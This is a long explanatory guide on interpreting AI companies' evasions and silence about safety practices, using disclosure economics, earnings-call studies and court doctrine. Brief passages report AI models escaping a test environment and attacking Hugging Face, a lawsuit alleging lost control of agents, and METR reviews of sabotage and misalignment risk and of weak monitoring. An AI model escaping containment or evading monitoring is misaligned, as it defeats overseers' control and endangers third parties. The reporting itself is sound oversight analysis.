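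Bull and Mayer found 30 ways of not answering and sorted them into 11 groups. One group was openly declining to answer. Others included ignoring the question, attacking it, attacking the interviewer, making a political point, giving an incomplete answer, and claiming to have answered already. Political interviewers press for embarrassing answers, and Bull and Mayer counted evasions that Gow's program would have missed, so we can't conclude that politicians are five times as evasive as executives.

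Listeners often miss these evasions too. In experiments published in 2011, Todd Rogers and Michael Norton showed people a political debate in which a speaker gave the same answer about health care after different questions. Most viewers noticed the dodge when the question was about terrorism, but far fewer did when it was about illegal drug use, which is closer to health care. Viewers also thought better of a speaker who fluently answered a similar question than of one who haltingly answered the question asked. They spotted the dodge much more often when the researchers kept the question on the screen during the answer. Anyone reading a company's statement can also put the exact question next to it.

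### Non-answers from AI companies

The table combines these classifications and adds referral, which is common in written replies. It leaves out "legal affairs" because a lawsuit is a possible reason for refusing, deferring or staying silent, not a separate way of declining to answer.

| Kind | What the company does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Sends no reply, or leaves the question blank | xAI and the 2026 safety survey |
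| Refusal | Declines to share the information | Anthropic staff on the terms of the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Inability | Says it doesn't know | Anthropic's chief executive on a reported air strike |
| Deferral | Promises the information later | Google and its Gemini 2.5 model card |
| Referral | Points to documents that may not contain the answer | Anthropic on emergency planning |
| Substitution | Answers an easier question | Meta on its private whistleblowing policy |
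| Partial answer | Gives some of the information, or is too vague | Two companies that had "substantially implemented" their frameworks |
| Attack | Criticises the question or the questioner | xAI's reply to reporters |

Amodei said he did not know how the military had used Claude in the reported strike. That may well have been true, since armed forces don't usually show suppliers their targeting decisions. But he also maintained that the use broke none of the company's red lines, and to be sure of that, he would have needed to know at least a little about it. When a company says "we don't know", a good follow-up is to ask whether it has any right to find out, and whether it has tried.

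Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without the model card it had promised, and published one about three weeks later. It explained the delay by saying the model was still experimental, although the public could already use it. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the delay drew scrutiny from British lawmakers because of Google's public commitments.

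That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promises. Google replied that it was keeping them, and that its models underwent rigorous checks, including by the UK's AI Security Institute. It didn't say when those checks took place, although the lawmakers' complaint was about what Google had done before the release. When TIME asked specifically about the timing, Google said it had shared the model with the institute only after releasing it.

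xAI's reply was cruder. In January 2026 Reuters reported that the company had responded to a question about sexualised images of children made with its Grok model with the words "Legacy Media Lies". Other news organisations got similar automatic replies. A reply that goes to every reporter, whatever the question, can't contain the information that any of them asked for, and it isn't a denial of any particular fact either.

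### Who fills in the questionnaires?

The Future of Life Institute emailed its safety survey to nine companies on 20 April 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai returned it. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, though xAI had answered before.

Stanford CRFM (2025) lists seven companies that submitted their own reports for the December 2025 Transparency Index: IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta. The index team wrote the reports for Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. So Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI filled in neither form. Anthropic filled in one but not the other, so a missing form doesn't always mean a company refuses to talk to outsiders.

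A company can submit a report about itself and still leave questions unanswered. Stanford HAI found that ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the key information about their environmental impact, such as energy and water use. The ten included AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google and OpenAI, which had all submitted their own reports.

The safety survey had gaps as well. The Institute told companies that they could skip questions that were difficult or inconvenient to answer. All five respondents said whether they had commissioned independent tests of their latest model before release, and four said they had. Only two gave the longest continuous period that any evaluator had with the model, and both chose "more than two weeks". Each of the three questions about how companies control models that only their own staff use also got only two answers.

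Some of the completed boxes on the form contained non-answers. Meta reported that its whistleblowing policy was private. When asked why, it replied that the policy was comprehensive, that all its personnel could read it, and that its public code of conduct summarised it. This information is useful but doesn't explain why the policy is private.

Two respondents said they had "substantially implemented" their safety frameworks. Respondents who chose this option were supposed to list the parts they had not yet implemented and when they expected to finish, but neither listed any parts. Outsiders therefore know that parts of both frameworks were still not implemented in mid-2026, but not which ones. An analyst would want to know whether outside review was among them.

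Another question listed five emergency measures, such as a tested way to withdraw a model within 12 hours and a live drill in the past year, and asked which ones each company had in place. Anthropic ticked none and linked to its Responsible Scaling Policy, a compliance framework and its transparency pages. A busy employee may answer this way when the information is in the documents. But the reader then has to search hundreds of pages, and if she finds no mention of a drill, she still doesn't know whether one took place.

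OpenAI's reply about the independence of its testers was more helpful. It said that METR and the American and British government institutes had no financial ties to it. It said that Irregular, Apollo Research and SecureBio had no governance ties to it, but didn't include them among the testers without financial ties. A reader can infer that those three probably had some financial tie, which a general assurance that all testers were independent would not have revealed. OpenAI added that it gives testers free credits to use its models and doesn't regard the credits as a financial incentive.

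### Seven questions for OpenAI

On 4 August 2025, more than 100 experts, public figures, former OpenAI staff and civil society groups published an open letter about OpenAI's plan to restructure. They accused the company of "sitting on both sides of the table in a closed boardroom" (quoted in Al-Sibai, *Top AI Experts Concerned That OpenAI Has Betrayed Humankind*). Encode (2025), an advocacy group whose general counsel helped to organise the letter, listed the letter's seven questions. In the table, AGI means artificial general intelligence, or roughly human-level AI.

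| Question | What outsiders later learned | How they learned it |
|---|---|---|
| Would OpenAI keep a legal duty to put its charitable mission first? | Yes for safety and security decisions, otherwise no | Agreement with California's attorney general, October 2025 |
| Would the nonprofit lose its power? | It lost management control, but it appoints the company's directors and can halt a release | Agreement with California's attorney general, October 2025 |
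| Did the nonprofit's directors have financial conflicts of interest? | Partly answered: most of the company's directors must be independent, but its board decides who counts | Agreement with California's attorney general, October 2025 |
| Would the caps on investors' profits stay? | No, but the full details of the old caps are still secret | OpenAI's announcement in May 2025, before the letter |
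| Would OpenAI sell AGI commercially? | It is free to, and Microsoft's rights now cover AGI | OpenAI's post about its Microsoft deal, October 2025 |
| Would OpenAI stand by its Charter? | It must publish the Charter as its guiding principles, but it hasn't explained how one central pledge would work | Agreement with California's attorney general, October 2025 |
| Would OpenAI release the operating agreement between the nonprofit and the company? | Apparently not in full, though the new company's certificate of incorporation is public | Corporate filing, October 2025 |

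The judgements in the middle column rely heavily on Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). The statement is not neutral, because it comes from people who helped organise the letter, but it cites public documents that anyone can check. The Charter pledge is OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a careful rival that is close to building AGI, and to help it instead.

Most of the answers arrived twelve weeks after the letter, through the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Unlike the signatories, Rob Bonta, the attorney general, could object to the restructuring. He also made his consent conditional on the accuracy of what OpenAI had told him, so a false answer could have lost OpenAI the deal. OpenAI had already treated his office as the most important audience. After nonprofits and labour leaders petitioned Bonta about the plan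 in April 2025, OpenAI (2025) wrote to him the next month that their petition contained "serious misconceptions". Outsiders who can't get an answer may do better to persuade a regulator to ask.

The agreement left new gaps. It gives the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee authority under a board document of 15 September 2024 that OpenAI has not published. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), OpenAI also hadn't publicly explained which decisions count as "safety and security", so nobody outside could tell how much power the committee had. Critics still didn't know the details of the company's conflict-of-interest policy. By October 2026, nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sat on the company's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, another critical review.

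The answer most relevant to the analyst's question came in May 2026, when Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a release, had caused other delays by asking for more information, and had met no pushback. This is sworn evidence that a body at OpenAI has used its power to hold back models. It would be stronger if the public knew which models were delayed, for how long, and whether an outside evaluator's findings had prompted the delays.

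### Good reasons to decline

An honest company will sometimes refuse to answer. A company in a lawsuit has to assume that the other side will quote whatever it says, and a court may have ordered it to keep some documents confidential. These are good reasons not to discuss the disputed events, but they don't justify refusing to explain a published policy unrelated to the case.

Security can also justify refusing to answer, for instance when the question is about an unfixed software flaw or how the company guards its model weights. But a company can usually say, without describing its defences, whether an outside firm has checked them.

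Sometimes the information belongs partly to somebody else. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that some evaluators, including government institutes, prefer not to make their full findings public. OpenAI also requires evaluators to get its approval before they publish results from tests on an unreleased model, to protect its own confidential information. The confidentiality may therefore benefit the tester or the company, and an outsider can find out which by asking the tester. METR published one of its evaluations after OpenAI reviewed it, and stated that the review had not changed METR's conclusions.

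Competition is a common reason for declining to answer in every industry. In May 2020 an analyst asked the chief executive of Monster Beverage how the company would respond to a new energy drink. He replied that it had plans but that disclosing them would be inappropriate. That was reasonable, because a rival could have used them. An AI company has a similar reason not to say how long testers will have its next model, since the answer could reveal the launch date, but that reason no longer applies once the model is on sale.

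American securities law also limits how a company may promote itself before a share offering, and in 2004 Salesforce had to postpone its listing after its chief executive took part in a newspaper profile. *Non-Answers During Conference Calls*, a summary by Zakolyukina, Gow and Larcker of their own study, reports that companies are less likely to answer questions about future performance shortly before they sell shares or debt. The researchers attribute this to fear of lawsuits, but they also found that companies are more forthcoming overall before raising money.

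The limits on publicity still allow companies to publish ordinary factual information. AP (2026) reported in June that OpenAI had filed preliminary paperwork for a possible listing. Yet in August the company published a detailed technical report on how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. A company in that position has a good reason not to predict how safe or profitable its next model will be, but it has no comparable reason to hide how many days a tester had with its previous model.

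### Telling a reason from an excuse

A good reason for declining to answer identifies the law, contract or danger that prevents an answer, and covers only the information that would cause the problem. One respondent to the safety survey said it had not published its internal plan for keeping AGI controllable because the field was developing rapidly and many uncertainties remained. That reason would apply equally to almost any document about AI, including the ones the company does publish.

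An honest refusal is also consistent. If information is too sensitive to share, the company should withhold it from friendly and critical audiences alike, whether it is flattering or embarrassing. Anthropic was inconsistent about its Long-Term Benefit Trust. After OpenAI's board crisis in 2023, Anthropic assured clients and investors that the Trust couldn't cause a similar crisis, but it withheld from the public the number of stockholders needed to overrule the Trust. It may have had a good reason to withhold that number, but the reason can't have been that the Trust's powers were too sensitive to discuss.

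A company with a real reason not to answer publicly can usually offer something else, such as a range, a date when it will be able to answer, or a confidential answer to someone outsiders trust. For example, OpenAI's agreement with Bonta requires the company to give him the contract that sets out the safety committee's right of approval. The public can't read the contract, but Bonta can, and he has the power to act on it.

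Whether OpenAI was equally open with Bonta a year later is now in dispute. He began investigating the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and sent the company a subpoena, a legal demand for information. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that he sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it had "misled and endangered the public". According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, the complaint alleges that OpenAI responded to his demands with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. His office says the company admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times but didn't answer detailed questions about those incidents.

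OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had made an extensive and transparent effort. He said it had published its own report and an independent one, had notified the affected organisations, and would keep sharing information with the attorney general. He also said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major developer had found. No court has tested the allegations.

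The two accounts don't directly contradict each other, because a company can publish a long report and still not answer the questions in a subpoena. Pusateri's remark about other developers may be fair, but it is irrelevant to what OpenAI gave the investigators. If the complaint is right, OpenAI can't justify its public silence with the usual defence that it told the authorities in private. The subpoena and OpenAI's full response would show whether the complaint is right, and the lawsuit may make them public.

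These signs are useful but not conclusive. A skilled lawyer can write a specific excuse for an evasive company, and a tired press officer at an honest company may send a vague reply. An outsider should ask at least once more before deciding whether the company is being evasive.

### Wording the question

An analyst learns more by asking for something definite, because it is then clear whether the reply contains it. Gow and his colleagues found that requests for detail are more likely to get non-answers, but every company will say yes to a broad question like "Do you take external testing seriously?", so the answer tells the analyst nothing. In January 2021 a journalist asked a Delta Air Lines executive how many passengers the airline had banned in the previous week for refusing to wear masks. He replied, "Not a huge number, but a number." Everyone could tell that he hadn't given a figure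 because the journalist had asked for one.

Small choices in a question's wording can let a company give a true but misleading answer. The safety survey asked for the longest time any evaluator had with a model. A company that gave one evaluator fifteen days and another four days could truthfully choose "more than two weeks". The shortest time would be more useful to an analyst, and the time each evaluator had would be better still.

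She should ask one thing at a time, in neutral language. Larcker gave Overfelt the example of telling executives that their research has gone badly and then asking them to explain, which puts them off. It also lets them argue with the claim and ignore the question. She should define any word the company could stretch, such as "independent". In its September 2026 review, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI for specific numbers on the staff and money available to its safety committee, rather than a general description, so that readers could track the numbers over time.

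A form should also let the company explain why it isn't answering. A blank could mean that the company doesn't know, won't say, thinks the question doesn't apply, or ran out of time. The analyst could write:

*For each model you released in the past year, how many business days did each outside evaluator have with the final version before its release? Please give one number per evaluator. If you cannot, please say whether you don't know the number, a law or contract forbids you to share it, or you have decided not to.*

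She should decide what she will count as an answer before she sends this, because a friendly, well-written reply can make her forget what she asked. The replies in the table are invented.

| Reply | How to classify it | What to ask next |
|---|---|---|
| "We work with a diverse group of leading experts." | Substitution | The original question again |
| "Our longest engagement was more than two weeks." | Partial answer | How long was the shortest? |
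| "We don't comment on our partners." | Refusal without a specific reason | Which law or contract prevents it? |
| "We will share more in our next system card." | Deferral | On what date, and will it include the number of days? |
| "Evaluator A had 12 days. Our contract with Evaluator B forbids us to say." | Partial answer with a specific reason | Will B agree to release its number? |
| "Each evaluator had four days." | Answer | Why only four? |

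The last reply is the only complete answer in the table, though it may be the least reassuring. An analyst who treats candid answers with more hostility than evasive ones gives companies a reason to evade.

She should set a deadline, send a reminder, and put the same question to all six signers of the White House accord. If four of them give their numbers, the other two will find it hard to argue that security or competition prevents them from doing the same. She should also ask the evaluators, because a company takes a bigger risk in giving a false figure if it knows they may publish their own. SecureBio, not OpenAI, disclosed the four days with Astra.

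## What can be inferred when a company does not answer?

Suppose the analyst's deadline passes and one of the six companies still hasn't said how many days its outside evaluators had. The analyst might infer that the number is embarrassing. Economists worked out in the early 1980s when that inference is correct, and later research tested how people react to silence.

### Why the best silent company should speak

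Suppose five companies gave their evaluators different amounts of time, rated from 1 (almost none) to 5 (plenty). Each company knows its own rating and can prove it for free, but can't lie about it. Customers see only what the companies publish, so they rate every silent company at the average for the silent group. Each company wants customers to rate it as highly as possible.

| Companies still silent | Average rating of the silent group | What the best of them gains by publishing |
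|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 2 points |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 points |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 1 point |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 points |
| 1 | 1 | Nothing |

Each time the best silent company publishes, the average score of those still silent falls, which gives the next best a reason to publish too. Eventually only the worst company is silent, and customers correctly infer that its score is 1. Economists call this unravelling.

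Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, showed that customers can draw conclusions from a seller's silence even when the seller has no competitors and deals with each customer only once. In his example, a seller has boxes that hold up to 100 apples and can leave a box unlabelled but can't put a false number on it. A sensible customer assumes an unlabelled box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have written "at least three".

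Customers should read vague claims the same way. If a label promises at least six apples, the buyer should expect exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said so. Milgrom (1981) similarly argued in *Good News and Bad News* that if a salesman claims only that his product "meets or exceeds" a standard, the buyer might infer that the product doesn't exceed the standard by much. If an AI company reports that its evaluators had "at least five days", the analyst should assume they had five.

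Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the facts about a product. The seller then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst of those. If a company describes three of its eight outside evaluations, and the shortest of the three lasted ten days, the analyst should assume the other five lasted ten days or less.

### When a good company might stay silent

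Unravelling requires that the company can easily prove its answer, that outsiders know it has the information, and that they are sceptical enough to assume the worst when it says nothing. If any of these conditions fails, companies with decent news may stay silent too.

If nobody can check the answers, every company will claim the highest quality, so the claims will be worthless. Grossman argued that customers should treat a claim the seller won't guarantee as if the seller had said nothing. A seller who can't prove quality can sometimes guarantee a result instead, as a lawyer does by charging $10,000 for winning a case but only $1,000 for losing it. An AI company can do something similar by letting its evaluators publish how much time they had, because it will then suffer if it gave a false figure itself.

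Answering may also have a cost, as in a 1983 model by the accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia that Smith sets out in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*. Suppose publishing takes the equivalent of 1.2 points from each of the five companies. The 5 still publishes, because it keeps 3.8 points and would get only 3 by staying silent. The 4 also publishes, since 2.8 is better than 2.5. But the 3 would keep only 1.8 by publishing, and it gets 2 by staying silent with the two worst companies. Unravelling stops there, so anyone who assumes that every silent company is a 1 will be wrong about two of the three.

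The more disclosure would harm a company, the better its news has to be before it will disclose it. *Discretionary Disclosure* (2001) reports Verrecchia's later finding that companies disclose more readily when their information is precise, because withholding it hurts them more. The number of days an evaluator had is precise, and it is no longer a trade secret worth keeping once the model is on sale, so harm from disclosure is a poor explanation for refusing to give it.

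Competition is a better explanation than bad news for silence about unreleased products. Gow and colleagues found that American companies answered fewer questions on earnings calls when they faced more competition from Chinese imports. To check that competition was the cause, they used the growth of Chinese exports to eight other rich countries, because American companies' own circumstances are unlikely to have affected those exports. Their finding suggests that competition makes companies more secretive whether or not they have bad news, and the AI industry is highly competitive.

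A company may also be silent because it lacks the information. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold even facts that have no effect on the company's future earnings. One explanation, which Smith works through, is that outsiders can't tell managers who are hiding something from managers who don't know. Suppose 20 of 100 companies never found out their ratings and can't prove it. The other 80 are spread evenly across ratings from 1 to 5, with 16 at each. The 20 that don't know average 3, like companies overall. If the 1s and 2s also stay silent, the 52 silent companies average about 2.1, so the 2s do slightly better by staying silent. The 3s still publish. If only 10 of the 100 companies didn't know, the silent group would average about 1.8, so the 2s would publish too.

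In a later paper, *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, Dye found that companies disclose more when investors are more likely to know whether the company has the information. The analyst should therefore establish that the company has a figure before asking for it. An AI company must know when it gave an evaluator access to a model, so it can't plausibly claim not to know how many days the evaluator had. But it may not know how a military customer used the model.

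*Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) lists other explanations from economic theory for a company's silence. A company may hold back good news this year because publishing it would make silence harder to explain next year. A drug company may avoid discussing the risks of its products, even when the news is good, because it fears lawsuits. A company may also decide not to run a test so that nobody can demand the result. It then really has nothing to disclose, but a careful company would have run the test.

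### How people interpreted silence in an experiment

Jin and colleagues removed most of these complications in a laboratory at Harvard Business School. They recruited 324 people, most of them undergraduates, to play 45 rounds of a game in pairs. In each round, a computer gave the sender a secret number from 1 to 5, with every number equally likely. The sender could report it truthfully or say nothing, and the receiver then guessed it. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more when the receiver guessed high.

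Everyone knew that the sender had a number and could report it for free. If the receivers had been sceptical enough, every sender with a 2 or more should have reported it. The researchers ran three versions of the game. In one, people kept the same role throughout and never learned whether their guesses were right. In another, they switched roles at random but still got no feedback. In the last, they switched roles and learned the secret number after every round.

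| | Fixed roles, no feedback | Changing roles, no feedback | Changing roles, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders with a 5 who reported it | 97% | 93% | 95% |
| Senders with a 3 who reported it | 82% | 78% | 85% |
| Senders with a 2 who reported it | 42% | 43% | 50% |
| Senders with a 1 who reported it | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| Average number held by silent senders | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
| Average guess about silent senders | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |

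Senders with high numbers nearly always reported them, as the theory predicts, but more than half of those with a 2 stayed silent when there was no feedback. They were right to do so, because receivers who heard nothing guessed about 2.25 on average. Senders with fixed roles predicted this almost exactly, estimating that receivers would guess 2.27.

Receivers were less perceptive. Without feedback, they overestimated silent senders' numbers by about half a point, partly because they didn't realise how often senders with a 2 reported it. They did about as badly when the stakes were ten times higher. Even people who had played both roles tended to withhold low numbers as senders and to trust silent senders too much as receivers.

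Repeated feedback largely corrected receivers' overestimates. In the last 15 rounds, receivers who had learned the secret number after every round guessed 1.50 on average, when the true average was 1.46. Those with fixed roles and no feedback still guessed 0.59 too high. Jin and colleagues also showed people how often all the senders in their session had reported each number, but this made no significant difference.

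An analyst who studies AI companies is closer to the people without feedback. If a company refuses to say how much time its testers had, she may learn the number years later from a lawsuit, or never, so she has few chances to discover that her guesses about silent companies are too generous.

The analyst could also overcorrect. Jin and colleagues' figures imply that only about half of the silent senders in the game with fixed roles had the worst number, 1, and about one in six had a 3 or higher. A receiver who always assumed the worst would have guessed 0.73 too low on average, a bigger error than the actual receivers made. If all the receivers had been that suspicious, more senders would probably have spoken, but one suspicious receiver couldn't have changed the senders' behaviour. Likewise, one suspicious analyst couldn't change the behaviour of a company with millions of customers.

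People also misread silence outside the laboratory. Jin and colleagues cite research showing that studios tend to withhold their weaker films from critics until release, and that audiences don't fully account for this. Zhou and Zhou (2020), in *The Dog that Did Not Bark*, found a similar pattern among investors. When a company gave no earnings guidance, its shares later did about 0.41% worse than expected, so investors had not fully allowed for the bad news behind the silence.

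### What happens after a non-answer on an earnings call

Investors react to open refusals. Hollander, Pronk and Roelofsen (2010) studied the 2004 earnings calls of 681 companies, using people rather than a program to read the transcripts. The market reacted negatively when managers didn't answer, according to Liang and Carrasco Kind's account of the study.

A team that included a researcher at the Halle Institute for Economic Research in Germany reached the same conclusion with far more data. In *Analysis of earnings calls*, Wöbbeking describes how he, Andreas Barth and Sasan Mansouri trained a program to recognise non-answers from three-word phrases, such as "back to you". They used it to analyse about 1.2 million answers by managers of large American companies between 2002 and 2019. Share prices fell after non-answers and muddled answers, and investors had to pay more to insure themselves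 against further falls.

These price falls don't prove that the refusals caused the damage, because companies in trouble get more of the harsh questions that managers tend to evade. The researchers compared companies that were otherwise similar, but they couldn't observe everything that investors knew. The falls are still good evidence that non-answers tend to accompany what investors consider bad news.

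Liang and Carrasco Kind studied professional analysts' forecasts instead of prices. If a refusal only signaled bad news, analysts would lower their earnings forecasts after hearing one, and the forecasts would become more accurate. Liang and Carrasco Kind call this the signal effect, and they use "confusion effect" for the possibility that a refusal leaves analysts unsure what to conclude.

The researchers found that, on balance, non-answers confused analysts. After calls with more non-answers, analysts' forecasts had larger errors and differed more from each other. The link was strongest at companies that spent heavily on research and at those operating in several industries, which are the hardest for outsiders to understand. Of the different kinds of non-answer, only direct refusals showed this link.

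The two findings are compatible. Non-answers can be bad news on average, which is enough to push down prices, while a single refusal has too many possible explanations to be much use in a forecast. AI developers spend heavily on research, so their refusals are likely to be especially hard to interpret.

### Calculating what silence is worth

To decide how much a company's silence should change her mind, the analyst needs to estimate how often companies with bad news would stay silent and how often companies with good news would. She should define "bad news" specifically, for example as having given an evaluator less than ten days.

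Suppose a reader thinks a company is equally likely to have good or bad news, and that 90% of companies with bad news would stay silent, as would 60% of those with good news. Out of 100 companies of each kind, 150 would be silent, and 90 of those would have bad news. Silence therefore raises the probability of bad news only from 50% to 60%. If just 10% of companies with good news would stay silent, 90 of the 100 silent companies would have bad news, so silence would raise the probability to 90%.

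How much can be inferred from a company's silence depends on how many trustworthy companies also stay silent. People often notice that a company with something to hide would refuse to answer, but forget to consider whether an innocent one would too.

She shouldn't assume that every company with bad news keeps quiet. Smith notes that managers disclose bad news more often than the standard models can explain, perhaps because they want a reputation for openness or fear lawsuits if they withhold it.

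An outsider can learn more from an answer than from silence. Suppose 100 companies have bad news and 100 have good news, and 90% of the first group and 60% of the second stay silent. Then 10 companies with bad news and 40 with good news answer. Silence raises the probability of bad news from 50% to 60%, while a checkable answer lowers it to 20%, even before the outsider reads it.

The table applies the calculation to three kinds of question, with a variation on the last.

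| Question | Silent companies per 100 with bad news | Silent companies per 100 with good news | Probability of bad news after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every company refuses to answer it | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Most rivals answer it | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| The company used to answer it | 40 | 5 | 89% |
| The company used to answer it, but is now being sued over the subject | 60 | 40 | 60% |

When every company refuses to answer, a reader can't use silence to tell them apart, but may still learn something about the industry. None of the 12 safety frameworks in SaferAI's study included a promise to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Such a promise is easy to write down, and a company willing to make it would have stood out from its rivals. The most likely explanation is that none of the companies was willing. A reader can infer much less from universal silence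 when answering has a serious downside, such as helping thieves steal a model.

When most rivals answer, a company with good news has little reason to stay silent. An analyst can use the response rate to estimate how likely a silent company is to have bad news. Suppose she thinks 30 in 100 companies have bad news and 27 of those would stay silent. If 33 in 100 companies are silent, 27 of the 33 have bad news, or 82%. If 90 in 100 are silent, only 30% of the silent companies have bad news, the same share she assumed before asking. The White House accord has only six signers, so a response rate based on them will be rough, but it is better than a guess.

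A company that used to answer has shown that it could get the information and was willing to publish it, so an analyst should look for what has changed. xAI returned the Future of Life Institute's safety survey in an earlier year but not in 2026, so its failure to reply is more informative than that of a company that has never replied. Still, a company with good news to report could stop answering because of new managers, a lawsuit or an upcoming share sale. OpenAI named its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025, and it is hard to see what bad news about the provider it could have been hiding.

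A company's failure to answer several questions may have a single cause. If it ignores three questions because its lawyers have told staff not to reply to anyone, the three silences should count as one piece of evidence, just as several news stories about the same pledge would.

A company's silence about testing time is mainly evidence about testing time. It is weaker evidence about whether the company keeps expensive promises, and hardly any about whether it protects customers' files. In the earlier worked example, an invented company had a 30% chance of keeping its promise. Suppose it then refuses to give the number of days it spent testing, although most rivals have given theirs. If the analyst thinks 20% of companies that keep their promises would refuse, compared with 60% of other companies, that chance falls to about 12%.

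### Adverse inference in court

Courts use similar reasoning, called an adverse inference, when they assume that evidence a party fails to produce would have hurt its case. In *Armory v Delamirie*, a 1722 English case, a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith's shop, where an apprentice removed the stones and refused to give them back. The chief justice told the jury that unless the goldsmith produced the jewel, they should assume it was of the finest quality and set the damages accordingly.

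The case closely fits the conditions for unravelling. The goldsmith's shop had taken the stones, the goldsmith could easily have shown them to the court, and an expert could have checked their quality. If the stones had been poor, showing them would have saved him money.

Modern courts are more cautious about what they infer from silence or missing records. In American civil cases, a jury can usually hold a party's refusal to testify against him, but in a criminal trial it can't hold the defendant's silence against him. If a party to a federal civil case loses electronic records, the judge can tell the jury to presume that they were unfavourable to that party only if he intended to deprive the other side of them. English juries may draw conclusions when a defendant relies on a fact that he could reasonably have mentioned to the police but didn't, but they can't convict him on that alone.

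When evidence is missing, courts generally ask whether the party controlled it, had a duty to produce or keep it, and has a good excuse for its absence. An analyst can ask the same questions about an AI company. The company has no duty to answer her letter, so ignoring it is only modest evidence of bad news. Silence is stronger evidence when the company leaves out something that California's SB 53 requires it to publish, or that it publicly promised to disclose, because good companies have much less reason to omit it.

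An analyst shouldn't copy the courts completely, because they also want to discourage people from hiding evidence. The chief justice in 1722 had no evidence that the jewel was one of the finest in existence. His rule kept the goldsmith from profiting by hiding it, even if that meant the boy got more than it was worth. A scorecard that gives a zero for missing evidence works similarly and may be a sensible way to encourage disclosure. But to decide whether to rely on a company, the analyst needs the most accurate estimate she can make, and a penalty for silence would distort it.

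### Does punishing silence reward empty answers?

If analysts mark companies down for not replying, companies may learn to send empty replies. In the earlier example, 90 of the 100 companies with bad news stay silent, as do 10 of the 100 with good news. If those 90 each sent a friendly paragraph about their commitment to testing, and the analyst counted any reply as an answer, the analyst would mark down only the 10 silent companies with good news.

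She can avoid this by treating a claim that nobody can check as silence, as Grossman does. She then groups the friendly paragraphs with the missing replies again, and the probability of bad news in that group returns to 90%. This takes discipline because people often don't notice when a fluent speaker has answered a different question. But it can be done, since muddled answers in the Halle study hurt share prices just as refusals did.

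Long answers are harder to classify than empty ones. *Strategic complexity in disclosure* cites research in which some managers made their disclosures more complex to give investors more detail, while others did so to make the disclosures harder to understand. A 200-page system card could serve either purpose. The best approach for an analyst is to look for the one number she asked for and, if she can't find it, ask the company which page it is on.

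Treating every non-answer as bad news is harder to justify when a company honestly explains why it can't answer. If it says "Our contract with this evaluator forbids us to say", a reader can check that with the evaluator. If the evaluator confirms that the contract exists and that the company didn't ask for the restriction, the refusal is hardly evidence of bad news, and the reader shouldn't treat it like a reply that says nothing. Marking down every missing reply would also be unfair to small companies, which may not have time to answer a letter, while a large rival has a press office that can send a pleasant reply.

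A company may also decide never to publish a figure if it knows that outsiders will assume the worst should it later stop. The analyst can reduce this risk by accepting a reasonable explanation, provided the company gives it when it stops publishing and not after someone complains.

Outsiders can't do much about a company that avoids collecting the information. If they punish companies for withholding test results but forgive those that have none, they discourage testing. They should therefore ask whether a careful company would have the information. "We didn't run that test" may be a complete and honest answer, but if rivals routinely test for the dangerous capability in question, that answer should worry outsiders more than a refusal to share results.

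## Do outside judgements hold up when inside information comes out?

Outside analysts seldom learn whether they guessed correctly about what a company is hiding. Occasionally, though, a company opens its files to an evaluator, an executive testifies under oath in a lawsuit, or an incident becomes public months after it happened. Analysts can then compare what came out with what outsiders had believed.

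### Was the risk as low as Anthropic said?

In October 2025 Anthropic published a risk report arguing that its models were very unlikely to act on their own in ways that led to a catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could judge whether the hidden passages changed the argument. METR agreed with the company's assessment of the risk.

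METR agreed with Anthropic again in early 2026, but this time it criticised the reasoning. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development, based partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR found that the survey was weak evidence, partly because the sample was small, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied only on Anthropic's report. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

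By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the danger from misaligned models (models with aims their developer didn't intend) from "very low" to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic attributed the change to recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, but still thought its arguments probably supported "very low".

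Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's assessment of the new rating on 20 October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples left out of the public version also led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

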